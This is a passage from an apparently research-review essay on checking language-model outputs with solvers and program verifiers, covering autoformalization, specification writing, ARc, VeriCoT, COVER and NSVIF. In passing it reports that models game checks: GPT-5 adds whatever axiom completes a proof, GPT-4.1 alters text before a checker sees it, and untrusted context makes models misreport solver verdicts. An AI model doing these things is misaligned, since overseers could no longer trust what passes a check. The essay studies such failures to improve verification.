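Human reviewers classified the rejections for GPT-5.2 with tools, and two language models classified the others. At least 23.8 percent of that system's translations therefore compiled but had a different meaning from the textbook's text. One was a translation of the textbook's claim that any nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity. The textbook's claim assumes,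 without stating it, that the matrices are invertible. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, argue that such unstated conventions are why a translation can't be judged one sentence at a time.

Lean's error messages explain much of the gap. When GPT-5.2 could see them and had no other tools, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number accepted as faithful from 45 to 127. Of the 149 additional translations that compiled, 67 (45 percent) were not accepted. A closed loop improves what its verifier tests, and here the verifier tested only whether the code was well formed.

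The two newest models made far fewer mistakes, and most rejections of their translations came from judge errors or defective textbook statements. This is expected when errors are rare. If a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of faithful translations and misses 10 percent of unfaithful ones, 79 percent of its rejections are real errors when a system is wrong 30 percent of the time, but only 8 percent are when it is wrong 1 percent of the time. The new models' true error rates are still unknown because nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

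Programming specifications are harder than single theorems because they have to cover every valid input and output. In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote specifications for 581 competitive programming problems in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Each specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid or wrong ones. The tests included inputs that human competitors had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all the tests on 77.8 percent of problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 percent.

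Many of the faulty specifications were too weak. For example, if the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, a specification that accepts any position of that number will let a verifier certify an incorrect program. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 76.6 percent when Agarwal and colleagues counted only the tests that a specification should accept. Its score fell by almost 19 points when they added the tests that a specification should reject.

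Even when GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification, it often understood the problem well enough to solve it. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 such problems, each with a unique correct output, and found that the model had written a correct Python program for 153. It also judged its own specifications poorly, approving 49 of 191 that compiled but failed a test.

Studies of scheduling and optimization disagree about how often such errors go unnoticed. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined programs that called a solver and returned solutions that broke the rules of the actual problem. In a manual audit of 750 of the 837 cases, every error came from mistranslating the English description. In about 16 percent, the model had apparently matched the problem to a familiar type before reading the description properly.

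But *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) found few silent errors among 162 generated scheduling models. As written, 58 matched the reference result and 81 crashed. None returned a valid schedule worse than the reference. One reported a result below a proven lower limit, which is impossible. Such a limit would also reveal the error in the workshop schedule, because no valid schedule can fit machine 1's five hours of work into four. After researchers repaired the coding errors, seven models returned valid schedules worse than the reference, so some crashes had been hiding deeper faults.

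### Checking the translation

Experts had already vetted the formal statement used in the Riemann hypothesis proof, but most requests have no such vetted statement. One automatic substitute for expert vetting is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare it with the request. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that the second translation can hide an error made in the first. Asking the model to reason about the problem separately has a similar weakness. *VeriSimpl* (2026) compares a solver's results on simplified problems with the model's own reasoning, and its main failures came from misreadings that affected both. In a shift-scheduling problem, the formula and the reasoning relied on the same wrong interpretation of "start time", so the check passed.

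Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) translate a company's rules into logic separately from each customer's question. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how a model first translates the company's policy document into logical rules. Experts can inspect, test and correct those rules before anyone uses them. When a chatbot answers a customer, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. If the translations agree, a solver tests whether the claim follows from the premises and the rules.

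In one example, a park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but using them reduces the senior discount to 25 percent. A 10 percent tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Without credits, the cost is $35.75, so the answer looks right. But with $15 worth of credits, the cost is $35.34. ARc found this counterexample, while two Claude models approved the answer when judging it directly.

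ARc reached 99.4 percent "soundness" in a test with policy rules that no expert had vetted. An and colleagues define this as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. This is much weaker than a verifier's soundness, because a system that approved nothing would score 100 percent. ARc approved only 14.9 percent of the correct answers. Of its 179 approvals, 10 (5.6 percent) were wrong, compared with 30 of 396 (7.6 percent) for a panel of three language-model judgments. That difference could easily be due to chance, so most of ARc's advantage in "soundness" came from approving less.

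In a small case study of an airline's refund policy, ARc did better after people vetted its rules. Before vetting, it approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. With only 18 wrong answers in the test, it could still approve as many as 15 percent of wrong answers, at 95 percent confidence. The vetters had also used some of the test cases while correcting the rules. Vetting took several hours, much of it spent on exceptions and ambiguities. For example, the policy first stated that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and only later made an exception for those the airline had refused to board. The automatic translation turned these into two contradictory rules.

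*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check each step of a model's written reasoning. A language model translates the step into logic, and the solver tests whether it follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source document, the question or common sense. For example, to get from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", it adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The reasoning passes if the premises are consistent and every step follows from them.

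| Test | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| LegalBench-SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A pass was a useful sign on the logic puzzles but added little on the biomedical questions. Most passes depended on the premises VeriCoT added, since no more than 3.3 percent of the reasoning passed on any test without them. This makes VeriCoT vulnerable to the fault that Kim and colleagues found in GPT-5, which added whatever axiom would complete the proof. VeriCoT lists its premises so that a person can reject a bad one, and a second model can screen them. That model judged 84 to 96 percent of premises to be supported or reasonable, depending on the type of premise and the test. If a chain of reasoning needs four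 premises and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being acceptable, all four are acceptable only 66 percent of the time. The solver proves that the translated steps follow from the premises, but it does not prove that the premises or the translation are right.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* presents Astrogator, a system that relies on the user to judge whether a formal query matches the request. The query is written in something close to English, such as "create virtual environment with python="3.10" in /user/home/venv". Once the user confirms it, a verifier checks generated programs against it. Astrogator involves the user because only the user knows which programs would be acceptable, and no procedure can test a program against an intention that nobody has written down.

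Even an accurate query usually permits more programs than the user would accept, because it leaves details open. In the experiment, Astrogator accepted 277 correct programs and 70 wrong ones, so 80 percent of those it accepted were correct. In 49 of the 70 wrong cases, the task was to copy a file from one place to another on a remote machine, but the program copied it from the controlling computer instead. The verifier accepted these programs because they would give the right result if the file on the controlling computer happened to have the right contents.

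Astrogator can list such assumptions for the user to approve or reject, but its developers skipped this step in their experiment and accepted every program that satisfied the query. They also wrote all 21 queries by hand. The success rates, 83 percent on correct code and 92 percent on incorrect code, therefore measure how well the verifier works when the query is good and don't show whether users would notice a bad query.

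### Printing the answer from the verdict

Errors in reporting a verdict are easier to fix than errors in formalization. Huang and Deng tested five small open models, which almost always reported the verdict correctly when nothing in the prompt interfered. The only reversals were 4 by Llama 3.1 8B, among 240 cases. But untrusted text in a model's context can make it misreport a correct verdict, and warning the model reduces these errors without eliminating them.

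To catch every misreport, a monitor must compare the reply's conclusion, *ê*(*a*), with ρ(*v*), the answer that follows from the actual verdict. Suppose the correct verdict on the four-hour schedule is "unsat". A reply might correctly report that the solver found no schedule but still conclude that the jobs will fit. A monitor that checks only whether the reply repeats the verdict correctly will miss this error. If the reply instead misreports that the solver found a schedule and concludes that the jobs will fit, a monitor that looks only for contradictions within the reply will miss the error. Comparing *ê*(*a*) with ρ(*v*) catches both errors.

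A monitor that makes this comparison has to compute ρ(*v*), which is the correct answer. The controller can therefore print ρ(*v*) and ignore the model's conclusion. For the workshop, a few lines of ordinary code would print "No schedule finishes within four hours" for "unsat" and "A schedule exists" for "sat". The model's wording can't change that output, so the narration gap disappears. The certificate doesn't cover any explanation the model adds.

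This works only where the verdict determines the answer. Huang and Deng prove that in other cases the verdict alone can't settle the answer, but a partial check could still catch some errors. Their proof therefore doesn't support their stronger claim that no defense on the output can hold the rate of reversed answers below one in those cases. The programmer must also write ρ correctly, since a program that swaps "sat" and "unsat" would get every answer wrong. But ρ is short, and a person can check it once for all later questions.

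Printing the solver's verdict doesn't correct an error in the formula. If the formula lacked the overlap rule, the controller would print that a four-hour schedule exists. It could also print the schedule directly from the solver's values: job A on machine 1 from hour 0 to hour 3, and job B on machine 1 from hour 0 to hour 2. The user could then see that the jobs overlap, which a "yes" alone wouldn't show.

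## Is verifiability a property of the task or of the model?

The rule that one machine can't run two jobs at once is the same whichever language model writes the schedule, but some models write schedules that obey it far more often than others. Gasparro and Ciancarini conflate these two facts. They define operability as a property of a model, a mechanism and a domain together, and their conclusion first repeats this definition but later calls operability "a property of domains rather than of models". If the later claim were right, a company whose scheduling loop worked with one model could switch to any other and expect similar results.

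### Four meanings of "verifiable"

Someone who calls a scheduling task verifiable could mean any of four things:

- *The criterion is decidable.* A fixed procedure exists that settles, for any schedule, whether two jobs overlap on a machine.
- *A verifier exists.* Someone has turned such a procedure into a working program and supplied the data it needs.
- *The model can pass.* A particular model has some chance of writing a schedule that the program accepts.
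- *The loop helps.* That model gets more schedules right in a closed loop than with a single attempt.

If only the model changes, the criterion is still decidable, and the verifier still exists unless the old model was writing it. But the new model may be unable to produce output that passes, and a loop that helped the old model may not help the new one.

A decidable criterion and a working verifier don't help a model that can't produce an output that passes. In *The Third Restructuring of Software Form*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-Plus, a commercial model, to schedule three jobs on three machines. In 20 trials, a database with fixed constraints rejected all 20 schedules. Every schedule put two operations on the same machine at once, and 18 also started an operation before an earlier one had finished. When the model called a solver instead, it reported the correct shortest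 time in all ten trials. All 30 trials used the same small problem. The model also got no feedback from the database, so a closed loop might have done better than the direct attempts.

In another test, Lin and colleagues replaced the model with a program that made deliberate errors in placing 200 operations. At the highest error rate, the database rejected 45 and kept 155. They count the result as a feasible schedule, although it omits the 45 rejected operations.

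A very capable model can make the loop useless too. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of passing, *k* attempts improve on one by

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ* − *p*.

This gain is zero when *p* = 0, because the model never passes, and when *p* = 1, because it always passes on the first attempt. With three attempts, the gain is 9 percentage points at *p* = 0.05, peaks at 38 points near *p* = 0.42, and falls to 5 points at *p* = 0.95.

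In the maze experiment, running the code raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 44 points, but two newer models scored so high on the same mazes without it that they had almost nothing to gain. Ishay and Lee tested five models on the same puzzles, and the gains from the full loop ranged from 11 to 44 points. Those gains include the solver's own computation, but every model used the same solver.

If the verifier is unsound, trust in an accepted artifact also depends on the model, because a weaker model produces more wrong artifacts that the verifier might accept.

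### The case for the task

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) contrasts two kinds of criterion using a rule that a firm must disclose any material conflict of interest within three business days. Checking whether the disclosure went out in time is arithmetic on two dates, so the same few lines of code work whether a person, GPT-4o or a future model sent it. Deciding whether the conflict was *material* requires judgment, however good the model is.

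Majumdar agrees, describing the reliability ceiling as "a property of the task distribution, not of any particular model". But the ceiling also depends on what the prompt contains. Majumdar calls a task "ideally verifiable" if the full context would determine the answer but some of that context is missing. The examples include factual questions, ambiguous programming requests and medical diagnoses that need more tests. A disclosure record that lacks the date the firm learned of the conflict would also qualify. Adding the date makes the deadline checkable without changing the rule or the model. A "task" in this sense therefore has to include the available information.

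The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, makes a stronger claim for the task. The easier a task is to verify, Wei argues, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei also calls this "verifier's rule". It rests on five properties:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
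- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions, not only pass or fail them.

Whether people agree on what counts as a good solution doesn't depend on the model. How fast and at what scale solutions can be checked depends on the verifier and the hardware. But how closely the verdict tracks quality depends partly on the model, because a verifier that works well on one model's output may miss the errors in another's. The learned proof verifiers had this problem as the models writing the proofs improved.

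People can also change several of these properties by preparing the task. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do much the same for code. Finding a better catalyst for a chemical reaction fits the rule only if a laboratory can measure many candidates quickly. The criterion may belong to the task, but much of what Wei calls verifiability comes from the answer keys, tests and laboratory equipment available for checking.

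The verifier's rule is a prediction about what future models can be trained to do. If it is right, developers will eventually be able to train a model to meet any decidable criterion that has a fast verifier. In a 2025 blog post, Andrej Karpathy similarly calls verifiability the most predictive feature of what the new programming paradigm can do, because a neural network can practice on a verifiable task. Both claims could be true even though a particular model, such as Qwen-Plus, couldn't pass.

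Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks proposed for AI are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so they can't show that AI learned the easy-to-verify ones faster.

### The case for the combination

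Claude's first attempts succeeded much less often in Clingo's language than in Python. Gasparro and Ciancarini call this obstacle the *Symbolic Bottleneck* and attribute it to how much of each language appears in the training data. They recognize that it seems to conflict with their theory. Their three conditions are supposed to produce grounding, but a loop can meet all three and still fail because the model was trained on too little of the language.

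They reply that their conjecture always covered only configurations in which the model can write artifacts that it can repair, a condition they call "the falsifiable empirical boundary of the framework". They therefore predict that a loop that formally meets the three conditions will still fall short of perfect results where the model's first attempts are valid far less often than they are in Python.

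A theory can include a condition on the model, provided that someone can measure the model's ability before running the loop. Otherwise, the theory could never be wrong, because every failed loop could be blamed on the model. First-attempt validity is one such measure, but it predicts poorly. In the Clingo trials, the loop still succeeded in 29 of 30 cases. Either Claude's first-attempt rate there wasn't low enough for the theory to predict failure, or the prediction came close to failing in the experiment that inspired it.

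In the ABAP results, Llama 3.3 70B got no programs right in the first round but about a fifth right after feedback. Its first-attempt rate was therefore no guide to its ability to repair programs, which the proviso requires. A better test would be the share of faulty artifacts that a model fixes in one round, measured on separate problems.

The checking language matters even when the task and the model stay the same. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark, tests models on writing and verifying the same classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. All three languages have working verifiers, but the models did best in Dafny, where they fixed most of their early syntax and type errors within a few rounds. Verus was harder, apparently because a program must satisfy both Rust's strict syntax and Verus's own rules. In Lean, models often cited lemmas that don't exist.

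So whether a team gets a verified sorting program may depend on which verifier it chooses, even though a correct sorting program is possible in all three languages. The choice of model can matter just as much, even with the same verifier. When Li and Li added a failed proof and its error message to the prompt, Qwen did about as well as with fresh attempts, but DeepSeek-Prover solved far fewer problems.

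The task therefore determines whether a trustworthy check is possible, but how often outputs pass it also depends on the model and the verifier. Gasparro and Ciancarini's definition fits this conclusion better than their closing remark does.

### Can models tell which criteria are checkable?

Someone still has to decide which criteria should go to a program. In regulated work such as lending, a single rule often contains several conditions, which Rhodes calls predicates. A system that supervises an AI agent must send each predicate either to code or to a judge, usually another language model. Sending code a predicate that requires judgment is *over-claiming*. For example, a program that treats any mention of a conflict of interest as adequate disclosure would certify compliance even though nobody had assessed whether the disclosure was adequate. Sending a judge a predicate that code could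 check is *under-claiming*, which wastes a model call.

Rhodes tested whether models can do this sorting. The study used 832 predicates from six sources:

| Source | Predicates |
|---|---|
| IFEval, instructions that a program can check | 120 |
| MT-Bench, open-ended questions | 80 |
| EU AI Act | 175 |
| Guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator | 56 |
| Rules for a deployed credit agent | 73 |
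| Synthetic rules with known labels | 328 |

Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B labeled each predicate "decidable" or "judgment". The study used about 22,000 model calls, including variations in wording and instructions. Rhodes uses "decidable", by analogy with computability theory, for a predicate that a fixed procedure can settle from stated facts without interpretation. The label "judgment" doesn't mean undecidable in Turing's sense.

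Rhodes measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, written κ, which corrects for the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was between 0.92 and 0.99 for every pair of models on the clear cases from IFEval and MT-Bench, but fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on the 231 predicates from the AI Act and FINRA.

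GPT-4o and Llama were the pair with κ = 0.20. GPT-4o labeled 41 of the 231 predicates decidable, and Llama labeled 145. They agreed on 123, or 53 percent, and chance alone would produce 42 percent agreement, so κ = (0.532 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418) = 0.20. But Llama's list included 39 of GPT-4o's 41. Because the lists differ so much in length, κ couldn't have exceeded 0.23 even if Llama's had included all 41. The two models seem to rank the predicates similarly by how checkable they are, but use very different thresholds for calling one decidable.

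The next table shows where each model drew the line between decidable and judgment predicates. The regulatory text contained 153 decidable and 78 judgment predicates according to the reference labels, and the agent rules contained 24 judgment predicates.

| Model | Over-claimed, regulatory text | Under-claimed, regulatory text | Over-claimed, agent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
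| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

On regulatory text, Sonnet and Llama tended to choose code, while Opus and GPT-4o tended to choose a judge. GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulatory text but the least cautious on the agent's rules, so a team that chose it for its caution on regulations would have chosen poorly for its agent. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they name data fields, such as one recording a customer's consent.

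The error rates are less certain than the kappas because they depend on reference labels, which kappa doesn't use. A language model assigned the labels for the regulatory text, so a low error rate there may partly mean that a model resembles the one that wrote the labels. For the agent's rules, the rule set's own grading method supplied the labels, but it marked 20 of the 24 "judgment" predicates for both code and a judge.

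Rhodes also compared the models with one human annotator, who sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Agreement between models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, and GPT-4o was again the most cautious. This time, however, all four models under-claimed, missing 45 to 85 percent of the decidable rules, and over-claimed on only 3 to 18 percent of the others. The comparison therefore supports the finding that the models agree poorly, but not the finding that they err in opposite directions.

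Rhodes rejects reasonable uncertainty about hard cases as an explanation for the disagreement, partly because the models gave confident, opposite labels. But the instructions forbade hedging, so a model had to pick a label even when it was uncertain. Some labels also changed when Rhodes put the same predicate into a neutral template. GPT-4o changed 44 percent of its labels on contested predicates and 7 percent on clear ones. Labels could also change this way for cases close to a model's dividing line between labels. The shift between regulatory text and agent rules is harder to explain as uncertainty.

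More detailed instructions produced agreement without much accuracy. Given a decision procedure, boundary rules and eight worked examples, the models disagreed on 34 percent of AI Act predicates, down from 65 percent. Across both regulatory sources, 71 disputed predicates became unanimous, but the new consensus was correct on only 58 percent of them. A program that always answered "decidable" would have been correct on 75 percent. With eight different examples, also correct, the consensus was right on 76 percent of the predicates it settled. On the agent's rules, the detailed instructions did not change how much the models disagreed.

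The models were not the newest. Rhodes later added a small reasoning model, the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and it over-claimed on 92 percent of the agent's judgment predicates. Reasoning therefore doesn't automatically solve the problem, but this result is weak evidence about today's leading models.

The criterion still does not depend on the model. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama changes which predicates a system *treats* as checkable, but checking the three-day deadline remains a matter of arithmetic on two dates.

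### COVER

Since no single model sorted the predicates reliably, Rhodes built a procedure called COVER (COrroborate-then-VERify). Four models first label each predicate, and those that all four call decidable go to the front of the queue. A model then writes a check for the predicate, consisting of named facts to look up in the agent's record and a rule that combines them. COVER accepts the check only if it passes four tests:

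- *Structure*: the rule doesn't simply hand the original question back as a single fact to look up.
- *Groundedness*: it relies on fields that the agent can't write.
- *Sensitivity*: changing one of the facts can change the verdict.
- *Invariance*: the verdict stays the same when a program rewords the record.

If a predicate's check fails the groundedness test, the predicate goes to a judge. The test catches the easy mistake of checking an agent's claim against data the agent wrote. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from recording a customer's consent unless the customer gave it. Code can read the consent field, but the agent fills in that field, so the check would only confirm the agent's own account.

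Rhodes first tried a different second stage, which accepted a check if it agreed with a language-model judge. This stage admitted 43 AI Act predicates, of which 79 percent were decidable. But the judge always gave the same verdict on 16 of these, and only 67 percent of the other 27 were decidable, compared with 62 percent of all predicates with varying verdicts. Agreement with the judge showed that a check could reproduce the judge's answers, but both could be making the same mistake.

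On the agent's 73 rules, 49 of which were decidable, COVER's tests made fewer wrong admissions but found far fewer checkable predicates:

| Method | Admitted | Wrongly admitted | Share correct | Decidable predicates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 73 | 24 | 67% | 49 |
| At least three models agree | 53 | 9 | 83% | 44 |
| All four models agree | 41 | 7 | 83% | 34 |
| COVER's tests | 20 | 3 | 85% | 17 |

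COVER made fewer errors mostly because it admitted fewer predicates. It would remove 27 percent of the calls to a judge, compared with 56 percent for unanimous agreement, and Rhodes reports that it missed its target. It admitted only 20 predicates, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the share admitted correctly runs from about 64 to 95 percent, and the result is consistent with COVER doing no better than admitting everything. Unanimous agreement did much better on regulatory text, where 97 percent of the predicates it admitted were decidable, but it admitted only 21 percent of the decidable ones.

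COVER also keeps a learned model in the check. Code applies the rule, but a language model reads the record and fills in the facts. One check depended on whether the agent had given restructuring advice. The model gave the same answer every time, but that answer was still a judgment. Such a check isn't a symbolic verifier, because its verdict depends on how a learned model reads the record. It would become one if the facts came directly from fields such as timestamps.

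### Is the domain the right unit?

The disclosure rule contains a date that code can check and a standard of materiality that it can't. The AI Act also contains both kinds of criterion throughout. Gasparro and Ciancarini describe domains as operable or non-operable, but either label would be wrong about some of the criteria in financial regulation.

Even a single rule can be too large a unit to classify as decidable or not. By the reference labels, 66 percent of Rhodes's regulatory predicates were decidable, but the human annotator labeled only 20 of 53 rules (38 percent) decidable. The two samples and their labelers differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, a gap of this size would be expected if a rule is decidable only when all its parts are. If each predicate independently had a 66 percent chance of being decidable, a rule with two predicates would be decidable 44 percent of the time,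 and a rule with three 29 percent of the time.

Mathematical problems can't all be checked by the same method either. *CAPE* (2025), a proposal for enforcing requirements on model outputs, cites a finding by Su and colleagues that only 60.3 percent of mathematical problems have a single numerical answer that fixed rules can verify. A proof checker may be able to handle some of the others, so the figure applies to only one kind of verifier. *CAPE* calls a property verifiable if there is "a fact of the matter" about it. That test is too generous, because it would count the halting problem as verifiable even though no algorithm can solve it for every program.

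People also judge mathematics and code by more than correctness. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of predictor on 42 tasks in seven fields, such as predicting whether a project would merge a code change or whether a questioner would accept a mathematical answer. The first used only measurements that programs could make, the second added written criteria applied by a language model, and the third also learned directly from the texts and people's choices.

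For code changes, useful program checks included whether tests that had failed now passed and whether tests that had passed still did. Useful written criteria included whether the author had explained the change and kept it to a single purpose. For mathematical answers, the correctness checks barely predicted acceptance, with an AUC of at most 0.55. AUC is the chance of ranking a random accepted answer above a random rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. The written criteria reached 0.65 to 0.66.

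These results concern what people prefer, so they don't make a formal proof any less checkable. An elegant proof with a false step is still wrong. The results show that "Is this proof valid?" and "Will readers accept this answer?" are different tasks within mathematics, and that a proof checker addresses only the first. Spangher and colleagues add that what a written criterion can capture depends on the model that applies it, but this dependence affects learned judges and not programs with fixed rules.

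*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) classifies 2,464 grading criteria by the ability needed to judge them and concludes that the right way to verify also varies between criteria in the same set. Some criteria require access to a file's internal structure or to the state of the agent's working environment, which the system loses when it converts everything to plain text. For example, a program can't check whether a spreadsheet computes its totals with formulas if it is given only the displayed numbers. The paper proposes running the verifier in the same environment as the agent, with the same files and tools.

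The criterion is a better unit for assessing verifiability than the domain, provided that one also states what information the verifier has. For an exam timetable, a program with a complete enrollment list can check that no student has two exams at once and that no exam falls on a Sunday. Assessing whether the timetable is convenient requires a judge, although this criterion is part of the same request and domain.

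## Can tasks without a decidable answer be brought into the loop?

A program can count the students who have two exams on the same day, but it cannot settle whether an exam timetable is convenient if competent judges disagree. Gasparro and Ciancarini leave unresolved whether an open-ended task can be grounded through an intermediate artifact that a program can check. Researchers have tried splitting a request so that code checks only some of its parts, having a model write the verifier, and formalizing one narrow question completely.

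### Splitting the request

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a debate that has at most 200 words, cites two sources and is fair to both sides. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, present NSVIF, a system for checking whether an output follows instructions like these. A language model first lists the separate constraints and writes a formula that combines them, which here would be

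*W* ∧ *C* ∧ *F*,

where ∧ means "and", and *W*, *C* and *F* stand for the word limit, the citations and fairness. The model then writes a Python program for each constraint that code can check and a prompt for a language-model judge for each of the others. Z3, an SMT solver, combines the results into one verdict.

| Part of the request | What code can check | What is left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
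| At most 200 words | The word count | Nothing, once someone defines a word |
| Cites two sources | Two different entries from a supplied list | Whether the sources support the claims |
| Fair to both sides | Nothing | All of it |

If the code that checks length is correct, it rejects every 230-word summary regardless of the judge's verdict. Only the judge checks for bias, so a biased summary of the right length passes whenever the judge misses the bias. If the model writes only such summaries and the judge has an independent 20 percent chance of missing the bias in each, a loop with five attempts will accept one with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

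Dividing *F* into smaller questions still requires judgment. The judge could decide separately whether the summary gives each side's main argument, whether it states both accurately, and whether its wording is neutral. If the judge answers each question correctly 90 percent of the time, independently, then using three questions instead of one lowers the pass rate for a summary that fails only one of them from 10 percent to 8, but it also lowers the pass rate for a fair summary from 90 percent to 73.

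Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 outputs from English writing tasks, 429 of which broke an instruction. All the verifiers in the table used GPT-4.1.

| Verifier | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for the whole request | 80.9% | 0.5% |
| Three model roles that debate | 27.3% | 15.3% |
| Separate constraints, all judged by the model | 18.9% | 12.5% |
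| NSVIF, with code where possible | 5.4% | 4.6% |

The single judge often missed word-limit violations because GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. Checking the constraints separately helped a great deal, and replacing the judge with code where possible helped further.

NSVIF accepted 23 wrong outputs, all for the same reason. When GPT-4.1 called a checking program, it altered the text instead of copying it, and the altered version met the constraints. A controller that passed the original text straight to the program would prevent this. The judge caused 12 of the 18 wrong rejections.

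The judge therefore caused no wrong acceptances, but it only had to assess tone and topic. Su and colleagues chose these because people disagree about them less than about qualities such as clarity and fluency. Fairness is closer to the qualities they left out, so the test is weak evidence of how well a judge would assess *F*.

Splitting a request also requires a model that can classify its parts correctly. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, misclassified at least one constraint in 508 of the 820 cases. It sometimes checked whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". With this model, NSVIF rejected about three quarters of the correct outputs and did worse overall than the single judge. Rhodes's COVER procedure is meant to prevent such classification errors.

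### Logic around a judge's answers

Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, split whole documents in a similar way. In their language, Logitext, an annotator marks the clauses that need judgment and writes the logic that connects them. One content-moderation policy classes a message as disruptive when

*C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ ∧ (*C*₃ ∨ *C*₄ ∨ *C*₅),

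where ∨ means "or". The first two clauses say that the message addresses a group and that a trait such as nationality or gender defines the group. The other three cover bias, violence and genocide.

"Americans love ice cream" meets the first two clauses but none of the others, so it isn't disruptive. A language model judges each clause, and Z3 derives the conclusion from those judgments.

The formula determines how much harm a wrong judgment does. If a message is biased and the judge also wrongly calls it violent, the verdict doesn't change, because either clause is enough. If the judge wrongly decides that a disruptive message doesn't address a group, the message always gets through. Oh and colleagues used a small model to check each message in a set 100 times against a longer version of this policy. The model got at least one clause wrong for most messages, and it usually got a given clause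 either right every time or wrong every time. Asking the model again would therefore rarely help, but rewording a clause might.

The solver does best at covering combinations. Someone testing a moderation policy might want an example message for every combination of clauses that breaks it. Z3 can list the combinations, and a language model can write a message for each one and check it clause by clause. Without the solver, GPT-5 missed more than 99 percent of the combinations that Z3 could list.

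Logitext's effect on accuracy was mixed. In a larger rerun on ten classification tasks, it beat an ordinary prompt with examples on seven, but its average accuracy was lower (62 percent against 64) because it did much worse on the other three. On a task about supply-chain certification, accuracy fell from 72 to 33 percent. Oh and colleagues found two main sources of error in their first round of tests. The model sometimes misjudged a single clause even when it could answer the whole question correctly, and annotators sometimes treated a list of examples as a list of requirements. The second is a formalization error, which the solver can't detect.

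### Having a model write the verifier

Zouak and colleagues audited 177 verdicts from counterexample verifiers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that 97.7 percent were right. They argue that such a verifier is better than a language-model judge when the question is decidable. The verifier's mistakes are already in its code, so a person can look for them once, whereas a judge can make a new mistake at every evaluation.

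But a mistake in a program also repeats. A coloring verifier that lacks the edge D–E will approve the same faulty coloring in all five of five runs. By contrast, if a judge independently misses the fault 20 percent of the time, a majority of five judgments misses it only 6 percent of the time. Once someone notices the missing edge, though, a single correction fixes every later check.

Whether one audit is enough depends on how often people reuse the verifier. Reading one program carefully takes little work per artifact if the program will check thousands of them. Zouak and colleagues had 4,707 programs, and their audit drew only on the 201 conjectures in the test set. The audit estimates how often such programs err, but it could not reveal a mistake in any of the other 4,506.

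They report that none of the four disputed verdicts came from a faulty program. That is hard to reconcile with one of them, in which the program accepted an object that met the hypotheses but didn't violate the conclusion, since the program is supposed to test the conclusion. In two other cases, the program rejected a valid object because the instructions described its format wrongly, and it rejected the answer "no counterexample" for a conjecture that was true. A single author did the audit, and with four errors in 177 verdicts, the true accuracy could be from about 94 to 99 percent.

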